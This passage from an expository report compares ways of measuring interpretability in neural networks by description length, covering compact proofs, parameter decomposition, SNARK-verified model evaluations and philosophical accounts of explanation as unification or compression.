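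It takes more bits to identify a feature in a longer list. Choosing 10 active features from a list of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, and encoding each feature's strength in 8 bits adds 80, for a total of 158. Choosing 7 from a list of a million takes about 127 bits, and their strengths add 56, for a total of 183. The longer list therefore gives a longer message despite needing fewer active features, even before counting the bits needed to send the list itself.

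Counting only active features therefore favours very long lists of features. In the extreme case, the autoencoder could memorise the data by giving every input its own feature. Ayonrinde and his co-authors applied the MDL principle to images of handwritten digits. The best features were substantial line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

This method compresses activations, which are the results of a computation. A short code for the activations of two neighbouring layers doesn't explain how the network computes the second layer's activations from the first's.

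### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the weights that carry out the computation. It tries to split the network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original, with only a few needed for each input. Early versions worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

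They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A singular value decomposition does this too, but they allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and choose them by their effect on the model's output. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues call this its causal importance, g. Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

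- The importance penalty adds up |g|ᵖ over all tokens and subcomponents, for some positive power p, so that each token needs few subcomponents.
- The frequency penalty gives an extra charge to subcomponents that many tokens need.
- The random ablation penalty measures how much the model's output changes when subcomponents are weakened at random. A subcomponent with importance g is multiplied by a number between g and 1, so a necessary one stays intact and an unnecessary one may disappear.
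- The adversarial ablation penalty measures the same change, but for weakenings chosen by a search that tries to make it as large as possible.
- The remainder penalty keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

The frequency penalty encourages training to separate mechanisms that share a subcomponent. It multiplies each subcomponent's total importance by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that total. If one subcomponent is fully necessary for 200 tokens, the penalty is 200 · log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530. If two subcomponents are each fully necessary for 100 of those tokens, the combined penalty is 2 · 100 · log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332. The importance penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour separating the mechanisms.

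The ablation penalties prevent a trivial solution in which each data point gets its own set of weights, chosen to give the right output on that point, and all the other sets are declared unnecessary there. Each input would need only one component and the output would be perfect, but the decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to the network's mechanism. The penalties require the output to stay the same whichever unnecessary components remain, and the lookup table fails this test because the components made for other inputs interfere. Its many tiny components are the opposite problem from the one in causal scrubbing, where the whole network could pass as one large explanation.

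The adversarial search resembles pessimal ablation, since both set the supposedly unimportant parts to harmful values. But finding bad cases doesn't establish that nothing worse exists, as a proof must.

### How well the decomposition works

About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Applying one takes about 1,500 to 3,800 multiplications, depending on the size of the matrix, so 205 of them take fewer than 800,000 multiplications per token, compared with 28 million for the full matrices.

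The complete set of 10,000 subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers and is not necessarily smaller than the network. As with the crosscoder, the potential saving is in the work for each input, provided that someone can supply and verify the list of necessary subcomponents.

The simplified model writes text similar to the original's, but its predictions are noticeably worse. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. Using all the subcomponents gave 2.72, but using only the necessary ones raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly Bushnaq and colleagues defined "necessary". The original model had reached such losses after only 8% to 12% of its training.

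Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders, which replace MLP layers with sparse networks trained to imitate them. With each method's usual training, the decomposition had a lower loss for the same number of active parts. It no longer had a clear advantage when they trained both methods for the same objectives, but it performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained for.

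Its resistance to adversarial ablation is limited. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Weakening supposedly unnecessary subcomponents in certain ways can therefore destroy the model's behaviour, and a proof that had to allow for every way of weakening them would give a very poor bound.

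Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but are not sure that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine small amounts of random interference from many unused parts until a decomposition that seems correct fails the test. This is the structureless noise problem again. They propose requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform. That is reasonable for studying or editing a model, but it isn't an option in a proof.

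They also acknowledge that their method shortens the description of the parameters used on a forward pass, which is "merely a proxy measure" for the description they ultimately want to minimise, that of the computation. Listing 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits, whatever those subcomponents do together. Suppose two of them add x and y to the input of a ReLU neuron. If x and y are always positive, the output is x + y and one can study each contribution separately. If their signs vary, the effect of x depends on y. The computation is harder to describe in the second case, although the list is the same length.

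Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams of information flow between subcomponents don't fill this gap, because they show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, which isn't enough to calculate the model's output. Early tests suggest that the interactions in the MLP layers may be simpler than they could have been, but there is not yet a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

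### Compositional description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to define the description length of an explanation in general. They represent a model M as a diagram D, which shows how its parts are connected, together with a function f for each part. An interpretation I translates those functions into terms a person can understand. The compositional description length is

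L(M, I) = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L(I),

where the sum runs over the distinct parts. The first two terms make up the representation complexity, the number of bits needed to specify the wiring and the parts. The last term is the interpretation complexity, the number of bits needed to specify the translation. Anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the translation can reconstruct the explanation, so the total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of it.

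Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, instead of adding a term for the remaining errors as ordinary MDL would. They argue that this is possible because a network's function is known exactly, whereas a statistician has to infer a model from noisy data. The limit applies to each part as well as to the whole, so an explanation of a network with several parts must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each one does, and "it computes max" would fail.

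Their parsimony criterion concerns a change from a model M to a model M′ that computes the same function and has a shorter representation. The new model gives a shorter explanation overall if and only if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

This follows from the definition by rearranging terms. Its practical value depends on measuring both sides, but the interpretation complexity varies with who reads the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues therefore focus on shortening the representation, and argue separately that people will tend to find short representations easier to understand.

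Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram:

| Representation | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4×64 matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animals and colours, with a shared intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
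| The same, but the colour output no longer uses the shared step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest and also the easiest to read, because the calculations for animals and colours are now separate. The direction of the change in length can depend on how many bits each part is assigned, though Gauderis and colleagues say the exact numbers matter less than the direction. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would take 2,288 bits and the separated version 2,320, so the matrix would be shorter even though it reveals no structure.

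Even with the original number of bits per parameter, 1,744 bits is not the minimum. The animal scores come from two matrices applied in sequence, with 136 parameters in total. Since the classifier is linear, one could multiply them into a single 2×32 matrix with 64 parameters, saving at least 576 bits. The scores would be the same, but the description would omit the intermediate step that the model carries out. Minimising the representation therefore preserves the model's computation only if the limit on errors also covers that step.

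The measure also counts repetition differently from proof length. A part that appears a hundred times in the diagram needs only one description of its function, plus the wiring for each use, whereas the computational trace records its operations every time. A network that applies the same small layer repeatedly could have a short compositional description and still take a lot of computation to check. Gauderis and colleagues have so far published only the theory, without applying the measure to a trained network.

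## Can a proof be short without any understanding?

Gross claims that nobody can find a reasonably short proof about a network without understanding it. He told Filan he wanted a measure that a powerful optimiser couldn't game. Whether proof length meets this standard depends on what counts as a proof and which parts of it count towards the length.

Gross and colleagues tested the link with understanding by measuring unexplained dimensionality, the number of values a proof still has to fill in by enumeration, given the structure it assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the four-number network as one table with a row for each of the 64⁴ inputs and a column for each of the 64 logits, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones for position, or about 2¹⁴ values. The sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³ values. Shorter proofs tend to leave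 less unexplained, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive.

I think this evidence is weak. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a proof that has to go through more values needs more operations. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the rounded figures show no clear pattern. All 102 proof strategies came from people who had already studied the networks, so comparing them can't show whether someone could find a short proof without studying the network first.

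### The choice of axioms

Gross and colleagues require that the time needed to check a proof grow in proportion to its length. The standard axioms of set theory meet this condition. Martin-Löf type theory, which some proof assistants draw on, meets it only if length is measured by the steps of the check instead of the text, because the checker can run a program to confirm that it returns a stated value. A proof could then consist of little more than the brute-force loop and its answer, and the checker would carry out all 2⁴⁷ operations.

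This rule doesn't settle which axioms a proof may use, and the axioms can make an enormous difference. Kurt Gödel announced a theorem about this in 1936. Let Z₁ be first-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers, Z₂ second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of whole numbers, and so on. According to the theorem, as Buss states it in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, there is no computable function f with the following property:

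if Zᵢ₊₁ proves a theorem of Zᵢ in n steps, then Zᵢ can prove it in at most f(n) steps.

Gödel never published a proof. Later mathematicians proved the result for length measured in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps, for arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

A standard example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence in fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the usual set of first-order axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If Peano arithmetic had such a short proof, it could also prove that the proof exists, which would contradict the sentence. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it, but only by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof. With the extra axiom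 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument above that the sentence is true becomes a short proof.

The effect also occurs with sentences that don't refer to themselves. Harvey Friedman found a statement about sequences of finite trees that has a short proof in second-order arithmetic. In Peano arithmetic, the length of its shortest proof exceeds 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, with a thousand 2s.

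Therefore, no fixed rate can convert proof lengths in one system into lengths in another. The consequences for compact proofs are smaller, though this argument is this report's own. A network with finitely many inputs has a brute-force proof in any reasonable system, so better axioms can't save more than the difference between brute force and reading the weights. For the four-number networks, however, that difference is the whole range of the measure, from 2⁴⁷ operations down to about 2¹³. Anyone who added a particular network's accuracy as an axiom would have a one-line proof, so researchers have to agree on the axioms before they compare proofs. So far this has been easy, because the published arguments appear to need only ordinary algebra and calculus, which any standard system can handle.

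### The choice of language

Description length depends on the choice of language, but here the invariance theorem limits the damage. If K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x in a general-purpose language U, then for any two such languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Each language needs an interpreter to run programs written in the other, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

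If each interpreter takes 5,000 bits, an explanation that is a million bits shorter in one language is also shorter in the other, but the order may be reversed if the difference is only 80 bits. One can even design a language to favour a particular explanation, by using the single digit 0 for that explanation and a 1 followed by an ordinary program for every other description. The favoured explanation then takes 1 bit, and everything else takes only one bit more than before. Hilton's totals for the Boolean circuit, 23 bits for the full explanation and about 107 for the partial ones, are small enough for the choice of language to matter. They also depend on his choice of reference class.

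Even in an agreed language, no program can find the length of the shortest description of every string. If one could, we could use it to write a new program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose shortest description takes more than a million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the new program might take only 10,000 bits, and it is itself a description of that string, which is a contradiction. Trying all the short programs doesn't help, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones.

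Compact proofs don't have this problem in principle, though this point is again the author's own. Given a formal system and a bound, one could list every string up to the length of the brute-force proof and check whether each one proves the bound. Every check finishes, so the search would eventually find the shortest proof. In practice there are too many strings to check. Gross told Filan that one should compare existing proofs with the best combination of length and tightness that any proof could achieve. He hadn't worked out where that limit lies for the four-number networks, but thought the shortest proofs could still improve.

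### What costs nothing

Searching through all possible strings would find short proofs without requiring any understanding of them, and proof length doesn't count the computation used in the search. Gross's claim therefore can't apply to every way of finding a proof. It is more plausible as a claim about practical searches, or about what a short proof has to contain.

Filan raised the related worry that if an AI system learned to produce compact proofs, someone might read one and feel they understood no more than before. Gross replied that the proof would at least show that a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be translating between "the language of math and the language of your brain". He was optimistic about solving this if the proof was short enough, but thought the proof might have to be very short.

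The general argument Q isn't counted in the proof's length either, on the assumption that it is much shorter than the list of weights. That assumption may not hold for a fully formal Q for a tiny network. Gross said that verifying software has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so a computation C of a few hundred lines could need thousands of lines of proof or more, while the weights of a four-number network take up only 33 kilobytes. But even the shortest useful proofs record about two million operations, so Q would probably still be a small part of the total.

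Leaving out Q matters more if proof length is supposed to measure insight. The cubic proof's saving over brute force comes mainly from the theorem about pure sequences, which Q proves once for every network with the same architecture. One could prove this theorem before looking at any trained weights. Gross and colleagues say they tried to get the tightest bounds they could from as little understanding as possible.

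The author interprets proof length as a measure of how much checking remains after an insight, rather than of the insight itself. A two-page Q and a two-hundred-page Q get the same score if they justify the same C, and a discovery that saves no checking does not improve the score.

Ignoring Q also creates a loophole, which the author has not found in the literature. Suppose someone runs a network on every input and finds that it is right 99.92% of the time. They then write a C that compares any weights it receives with that network's weights. If all 8,300 match, C returns 0.9992, and otherwise it returns 0. This gives an exact bound for that network with almost no computation in C. Q has to prove that C never overstates the accuracy, and it can do so by including the whole brute-force calculation as a lemma about that network.

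Counting Q closes the loophole, because the complete proof is then as long as a brute-force proof. Researchers may therefore leave Q out only after confirming that it is short. If they counted it in full, they would have to decide how to divide its length among the 151 networks, since the same theorem applies to all of them.

### A quick check of a brute-force run

Cryptography offers a more serious counterexample, because it can make the result of a brute-force computation quick to check. With a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), someone who has carried out a long computation can produce a short string that lets others confirm the result without repeating the computation. The use of SNARKs as an objection to proof length is the author's own.

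The prover writes the computation as a long list of equations and encodes the values at every step in polynomials. Certain polynomials are equal if every step is correct and differ if even one is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the checker can compare them at a single random point. With 2⁴⁷ steps and about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from (a typical number), the chance of missing an error is roughly 2⁻²⁰⁷. The prover has to commit to the polynomials before a hash of the commitments determines the point, so it can't adjust them to suit the point.

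*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to models with secret weights. Customers normally have to trust the developer's benchmark results. With this system, the developer runs the model on each test input and publishes a proof that the output came from a model whose weights have a particular hash. If a customer later suspects that the developer has substituted a cheaper model, the customer can demand a proof that a model with the same hash gave a particular answer, and the developer can supply this proof after the answer itself. The proofs are zero-knowledge (the "zk" in the title), which means that they reveal nothing about the secret weights beyond the claim being proved, although this system does reveal the general architecture. Gross and colleagues found that compact proofs seem to provide understanding,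 whereas zero-knowledge proofs are designed not to provide it.

South and colleagues report the following costs for a single run of each model:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Prover's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
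| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

The language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 days to prove, though the work can run in parallel. The amount of work grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, and the main limit is memory for the prover's key. South and colleagues considered the system far too slow for the leading models of 2024.

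Checking a proof is much faster than producing it but slower than running the model. One run of the language model takes about 51 million operations, which an ordinary processor finishes in a fraction of a second, while checking the proof takes 2.69 seconds. The simplest way to certify a benchmark result is to bundle the proofs for all the inputs. This is useful if the weights are secret, but the bundle isn't a compact proof because its checking time grows with the number of inputs, as it does for brute force.

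South and colleagues also describe a version in which a further SNARK certifies that all the individual proofs are valid and that the developer calculated the accuracy correctly. The prover has to do more computation, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the accuracy, but the checker receives only one proof.

Suppose someone did this for a four-number network. Even at 0.3 seconds per input, the proofs for nearly 17 million inputs would take 58 days, and combining them would take longer still. None of this work counts towards proof length, because the checker only has to read the weights, confirm that they match the fingerprint, and check one proof. If that took about as long as checking the smallest network in the table, it would need tens of millions of operations, about as many as the cubic proof. The certified accuracy would be 99.92% instead of 95.3%, apart from rounding,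 but nobody would have learned how the network finds the largest number.

### Does a cryptographic argument count as a proof?

One can reply that a SNARK isn't a proof in the sense that Gross and colleagues intend. Cryptographers call it an argument because it is reliable only if the prover can't break certain cryptographic assumptions. The commitments that South and colleagues use also depend on a secret number that whoever generates it must destroy after the setup. Anyone who kept it could make the checker accept a false accuracy claim.

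Strings that the checker would wrongly accept therefore exist, even if nobody can find them. This disqualifies the method, because Q has to show that C never returns more than the true accuracy, and C would return more if given one of these strings as a hint. Adding an axiom that every accepted string is genuine wouldn't help, because the axiom would be false.

The reply is correct, but it excludes SNARKs because they could be wrong, not because they involve no understanding. Supporting Gross's claim still requires a reason to think that brute force has no similar deductive shortcut. Complexity theory gives a partial reason, though this argument is again the author's own. One can build a network that encodes a logical formula and is right on every input exactly when the formula is always true. If every correct network of this kind had a proof of its correctness whose length grew only polynomially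 with the network's size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, short deductive proofs exist only for some networks and must exploit something that sets those networks apart. This partly supports Gross, but a machine might exploit a regularity that no person could understand.

The exclusion is also harder to justify for the probabilistic version of compact proofs that Gross would like to see. In an interactive proof, the checker sends the prover random questions. Even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a tiny chance of getting a false result accepted, so the method needs no cryptographic assumptions. It can certify a count over all possible inputs with far less work than brute force. Excluding interactive proofs from a measure that allows a small chance of error would therefore require some other reason.

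One possible reason is the computation needed to find the proof. Cryptographic and interactive methods require the prover to do at least as much work as brute force. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, that means about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which nobody can carry out. Gross and colleagues' cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% for these networks and takes less than two minutes to compute. Knowledge of how the networks work makes the proof feasible to find, but proof length doesn't reflect this because it measures only the work of checking.

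## Is a shorter explanation a better explanation?

Compact proofs and surprise accounting both favor short explanations. Since the 1970s, some philosophers of science have argued that to explain something is to find a shorter way to account for it. On this view, a short proof about a network explains the network because the proof is short. If the view is wrong, a proof's shortness is at best a sign that it may contain an explanation.

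### Fewer facts to accept

The modern version of the idea comes from Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*. He asked why the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules, helps us understand gases. From the laws of mechanics one can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did nothing else, Friedman thought, we would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases, Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. His argument runs as follows:

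- Deriving one unexplained fact from another does not by itself add to our understanding.
- A good theory lets us derive many facts from a few, when we previously had to accept each of them separately.
- Other things being equal, a world is easier to comprehend if it has fewer independent facts that we simply have to accept.
- Therefore, science explains by reducing the number of such facts.

The remaining facts need not be familiar or obvious. Most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them, and quantum mechanics explains a great deal even though its basic facts are very strange.

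The difficulty is how to count facts. Joining four laws with "and" turns them into one sentence, but nobody understands more. Conversely, we can split any law S into two statements, P and "if P then S", where P follows from S. Friedman therefore proposed to split a statement only if we could have enough evidence for each part without having enough for the whole. This rule lets us split the four joined laws, because experiments on diffusion can support Graham's law alone. We can't split the laws of mechanics into P and "if P then S" if our only reason to believe the second part is that we believe S.

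Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that this definition fails. It allows a statement to explain something only if it doesn't split. But the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat, and their combination splits because the two laws clearly have separate evidence. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, accept the counterexample but think Friedman's basic idea can be kept. They suggest requiring that the derivation use every term in the explaining statement. The two gas laws then qualify, while "A and B" still can't explain A, because the derivation doesn't use B.

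Their own objection is harder to answer. Suppose one law entails two others. On Friedman's account, the general law explains the other two for a scientist who has separate evidence for each, because it reduces two facts to one. It explains nothing for a scientist whose only evidence is for the general law, because he has no separate facts to reduce. But whether one law explains others shouldn't depend on which experiments someone has done. Friedman could instead count any evidence that someone might conceivably have, but then every law splits into narrower ones. "All metals conduct electricity" becomes "all metals in Europe conduct electricity" and "all metals elsewhere conduct electricity", and no law explains anything.

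Hilton's surprise accounting has a similar problem because its totals depend on the class of circuits that might have occurred. In both cases, the size of an explanation depends on an earlier decision about what counts as one fact.

Roche and Sober also doubt that explanations always unify. A rose and a fire hydrant may both be red for separate reasons, and the correct explanation treats the two facts separately. They suspect that unification appeals to philosophers partly because a theory that unifies the evidence is often more believable. That would make unification a reason to accept the theory, which is different from what makes the theory explanatory.

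### Fewer patterns of argument

Kitcher kept the idea of unification but, in papers published in 1981 and 1989, counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is a derivation with blanks and instructions for filling them. One pattern in Newtonian mechanics is to list the forces on a body, set their sum equal to its mass times its acceleration, and solve for its path. This pattern works for a cannonball, a pendulum and the Moon.

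Kitcher argues that science improves our understanding by using the same few patterns to derive many conclusions, which reduces the number of kinds of fact we have to accept as basic. He concludes that a derivation explains something if it belongs to the collection of derivations that best unifies our beliefs, which is the one that derives as much as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict what may go in their blanks. Otherwise the single pattern "X, therefore X" would be enough to derive everything, much as the whole network would pass causal scrubbing as an explanation of itself.

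James Woodward objected that this means only the best collection explains anything, so a derivation that unifies even somewhat less explains nothing. If we applied this to the four-number networks, finding a better proof would mean that the earlier one had never explained anything. Roche and Sober point out that Friedman's theory doesn't have this consequence, because it allows a general law and a more specific one to both explain the same fact.

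Another objection concerns the direction of explanation. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ.

When the pole's height h is 10 metres and tan θ is 0.5, the shadow is 20 metres long. One can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow, as 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. Both derivations take one step and use the same law, but the height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round.

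Kitcher replied that we already explain the sizes of things by describing how they came to be that size. For example, the pole is 10 metres long because somebody made it that length. This pattern of explanation also works at night and for things that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add a second pattern without giving any new conclusions, so the best collection of patterns leaves it out.

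This reply works only if the reverse derivation covers fewer cases, which isn't always true. Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that Newtonian mechanics works equally well in both directions of time. One can calculate the planets' positions tomorrow from their positions today, or the reverse. The two patterns cover the same ground, but most people would say that only the earlier positions explain the later ones. Kitcher thought that our idea of causal order comes from the patterns that unify best, but in this example neither pattern unifies better than the other.

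Compact proofs largely avoid the problem because they derive the network's behaviour from its weights, which is also the direction in which the network works. Description length doesn't depend on direction, so a code that predicts an early layer's activations from a later layer's could be just as short as one that does the reverse, even though the later layer has no effect on the early one.

### Compression in a person's head

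Friedman and Kitcher compared bodies of scientific knowledge. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, compares people. He remembers a fellow graduate student who memorised a complete proof that a certain system of logic is sound, so that he could write it down quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one line, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less, mainly the rules of the system and the fact that the proof is an induction on the length of derivations, and can reconstruct the rest. Wilkenfeld's argument is roughly this:

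- Someone who understands a subject can produce information about it that they haven't stored, including information about new cases.
- What matters is therefore how much they can produce compared with how much they have to store.
- Producing a lot from a little is what it means to have compressed the information.
- Therefore, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description.

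He measures the description with two-part minimum description length. What counts as useful depends on context. Knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses wouldn't improve someone's understanding of logic, at least for the purposes of a logic exam.

Some compressions may not help anyone understand a proof. A file-compression program might shorten the proof's text by finding recurring strings of symbols, but a student would learn nothing about the proof from the compressed file. Paul Humphreys made a related objection to Friedman and Kitcher in 1993. Logicians can replace all the usual connectives with one, the Sheffer stroke, where A | B means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A | A, and "A or B" becomes (A | A) | (B | B). A system with only one connective is more unified, but people find it much harder to understand.

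Wilkenfeld answers that understanding is a state of a person, so a compression counts only if the person can unpack it. Most of us would have to memorise a proof in the Sheffer-stroke system as a string of symbols, so we would have compressed nothing. I think this is a good defence of his account, but it weakens the case for using length alone. To judge whether a short description gives someone understanding, we also need to know what that person can do with it.

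In Wilkenfeld's example of noisy data, a quadratic curve captures the real trend in 22 data points, while a tenth-degree polynomial fits them more closely. Recording the polynomial takes less space than recording the quadratic and the exact error at each point. Wilkenfeld concedes that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those points. The quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world. The simpler pattern can't be defended this way for the four-number networks, because a proof covers a complete list of inputs and there are no further points to predict.

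Wilkenfeld makes only a limited concession about the direction of explanation. He doesn't think understanding always requires knowing causes, since in some contexts the main thing to understand about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is that it led to the First World War. If someone asks why an event happened, they may be asking for its causes, and then only causes will answer the question. But that restriction comes from the question rather than from compression.

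Some of the published response builds on Wilkenfeld's view. In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) proposes that what a person understands has the form of a graph that can be compressed. This combines Wilkenfeld's view with the older idea that understanding means seeing how the parts of a subject fit together.

### Two proofs of one sum

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because two proofs can establish exactly the same theorem and still seem to differ in how well they explain it. The usual example is the formula

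1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

A proof by induction first checks that the formula holds for n = 1, where both sides equal 1. It then assumes that the formula holds for some number k and adds k + 1 to both sides. The right side becomes

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is the formula for k + 1. The formula therefore holds for 1, so it holds for 2, so it holds for 3, and so on.

The other proof writes the sum twice, the second time backwards. For n = 5:

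| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Backwards | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Five columns of 6 make 30, which is twice the sum, so the sum is 15. In general there are n columns, each adding up to n + 1. Many people feel that this proof shows why the formula is true, while the induction only shows that it is. The induction also requires that someone has already found the formula.

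In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), Mark Steiner tried to say what makes a proof explanatory. He argued that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises an object in the theorem, and that we can see how the result changes when we substitute a different object. The pairing proof relies on the numbers being evenly spaced. If we replace them with 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, every column adds up to 16, and the sum is 5 × 16/2 = 40. If we use the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the columns add up to 26, 20, 18, 20 and 26, and the proof fails. The pairing proof therefore shows what the formula depends on. Induction can also prove the formula for squares once someone supplies it, but it doesn't show why the two formulas differ. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs seem explanatory without fitting Steiner's description, such as the standard proof that a continuous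 function can't go from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero.

Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove. Instead of starting at 1, an induction could show that a formula holds for 5, and that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1 and, when k is greater than 1, for k − 1. If the ordinary induction explains why the formula holds for every number, then the formula's truth for 1 helps explain its truth for 5. But if the induction from 5 is also explanatory, the formula's truth for 5 helps explain its truth for 1. Explanations can't be circular, and Lange saw no good reason to accept only one of these proofs as explanatory.

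Alan Baker replied in 2010 that there is a reason, because the proof that starts at 5 needs an extra step. In effect, he used simplicity to decide which proof explains. Miguel Hoeltje, Benjamin Schnieder and Alex Steinberg, who also defended induction, questioned Lange's step from the general statement to its instance for the number 5. They found it more natural to say that a general statement is true because all its instances are than the reverse.

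Length doesn't settle the dispute. On paper, both proofs take a few lines. In a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the pairing proof would probably be longer. It needs rules for reversing a sum of n terms and for adding two sums column by column, and for arbitrary n these rules are usually proved by induction. If the system already has both rules as lemmas, the pairing proof is short again. The proof that Steiner and Lange consider less explanatory can therefore be the shorter one, and which proof is shorter may depend on which lemmas are already available.

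Another of Lange's examples supports the link between length and explanation. Choose a row, column or diagonal on the 3-by-3 keypad of a calculator, then type its three digits forwards and backwards, as in 123321 or 753357. There are 16 such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. One can prove this with 16 divisions, which leave the result looking like a coincidence. Alternatively, one can notice that the digits always go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The number is then

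111,111a + 12,210d = 37 × 33 × (91a + 10d).

One calculation now covers all 16 cases and shows what they have in common. In Lange's account (2014), a proof explains a striking feature of a result by using a similar feature of the problem. Here the striking feature is that every number on the list has the same divisor, and the proof traces this to another property they all share.

The keypad proof replaces a list of cases, just as a compact proof replaces brute force, and it is both shorter and more explanatory than the list. But both proofs of the sum already cover every n with a single argument, and their difference in length is little help in judging which explains more. This suggests that proof length is a more reliable measure of understanding when comparing a compact proof with brute force than when comparing two compact proofs.

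### What compact proofs leave out

If length is only part of what makes an explanation good, which other qualities does the compact-proof method measure? In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi list the virtues that philosophers of science have proposed and define many of them mathematically. They use "virtue" to mean a quality that makes an explanation more likely to be true.

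Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data. Precision measures how narrowly it predicts, so "dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall". Co-explanation measures how much an explanation connects separate observations:

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E))].

Suppose an explanation E implies that two lamps are always both on or both off, with equal probability. Under E, each lamp has a probability of ½ of being on, and the probability that both are on is also ½. If the lamps were independent, the probability that both are on would be only ¼. When both are on, the co-explanation is log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. Unification is the co-explanation expected before seeing the data.

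Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts things that nobody knew when it was proposed. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes would make it worse, taking both accuracy and complexity into account. They borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter would work equally well with different gods. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is harder to change, and it also predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

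They say that compact proofs favor precise explanations, as well as accurate and simple ones, because precision helps to tighten the bound. A non-vacuous bound also generally requires an explanation of the mechanism. Simplicity rules out the computational trace as a good explanation. The trace is accurate, precise and testable, but it compresses nothing and treats every input separately.

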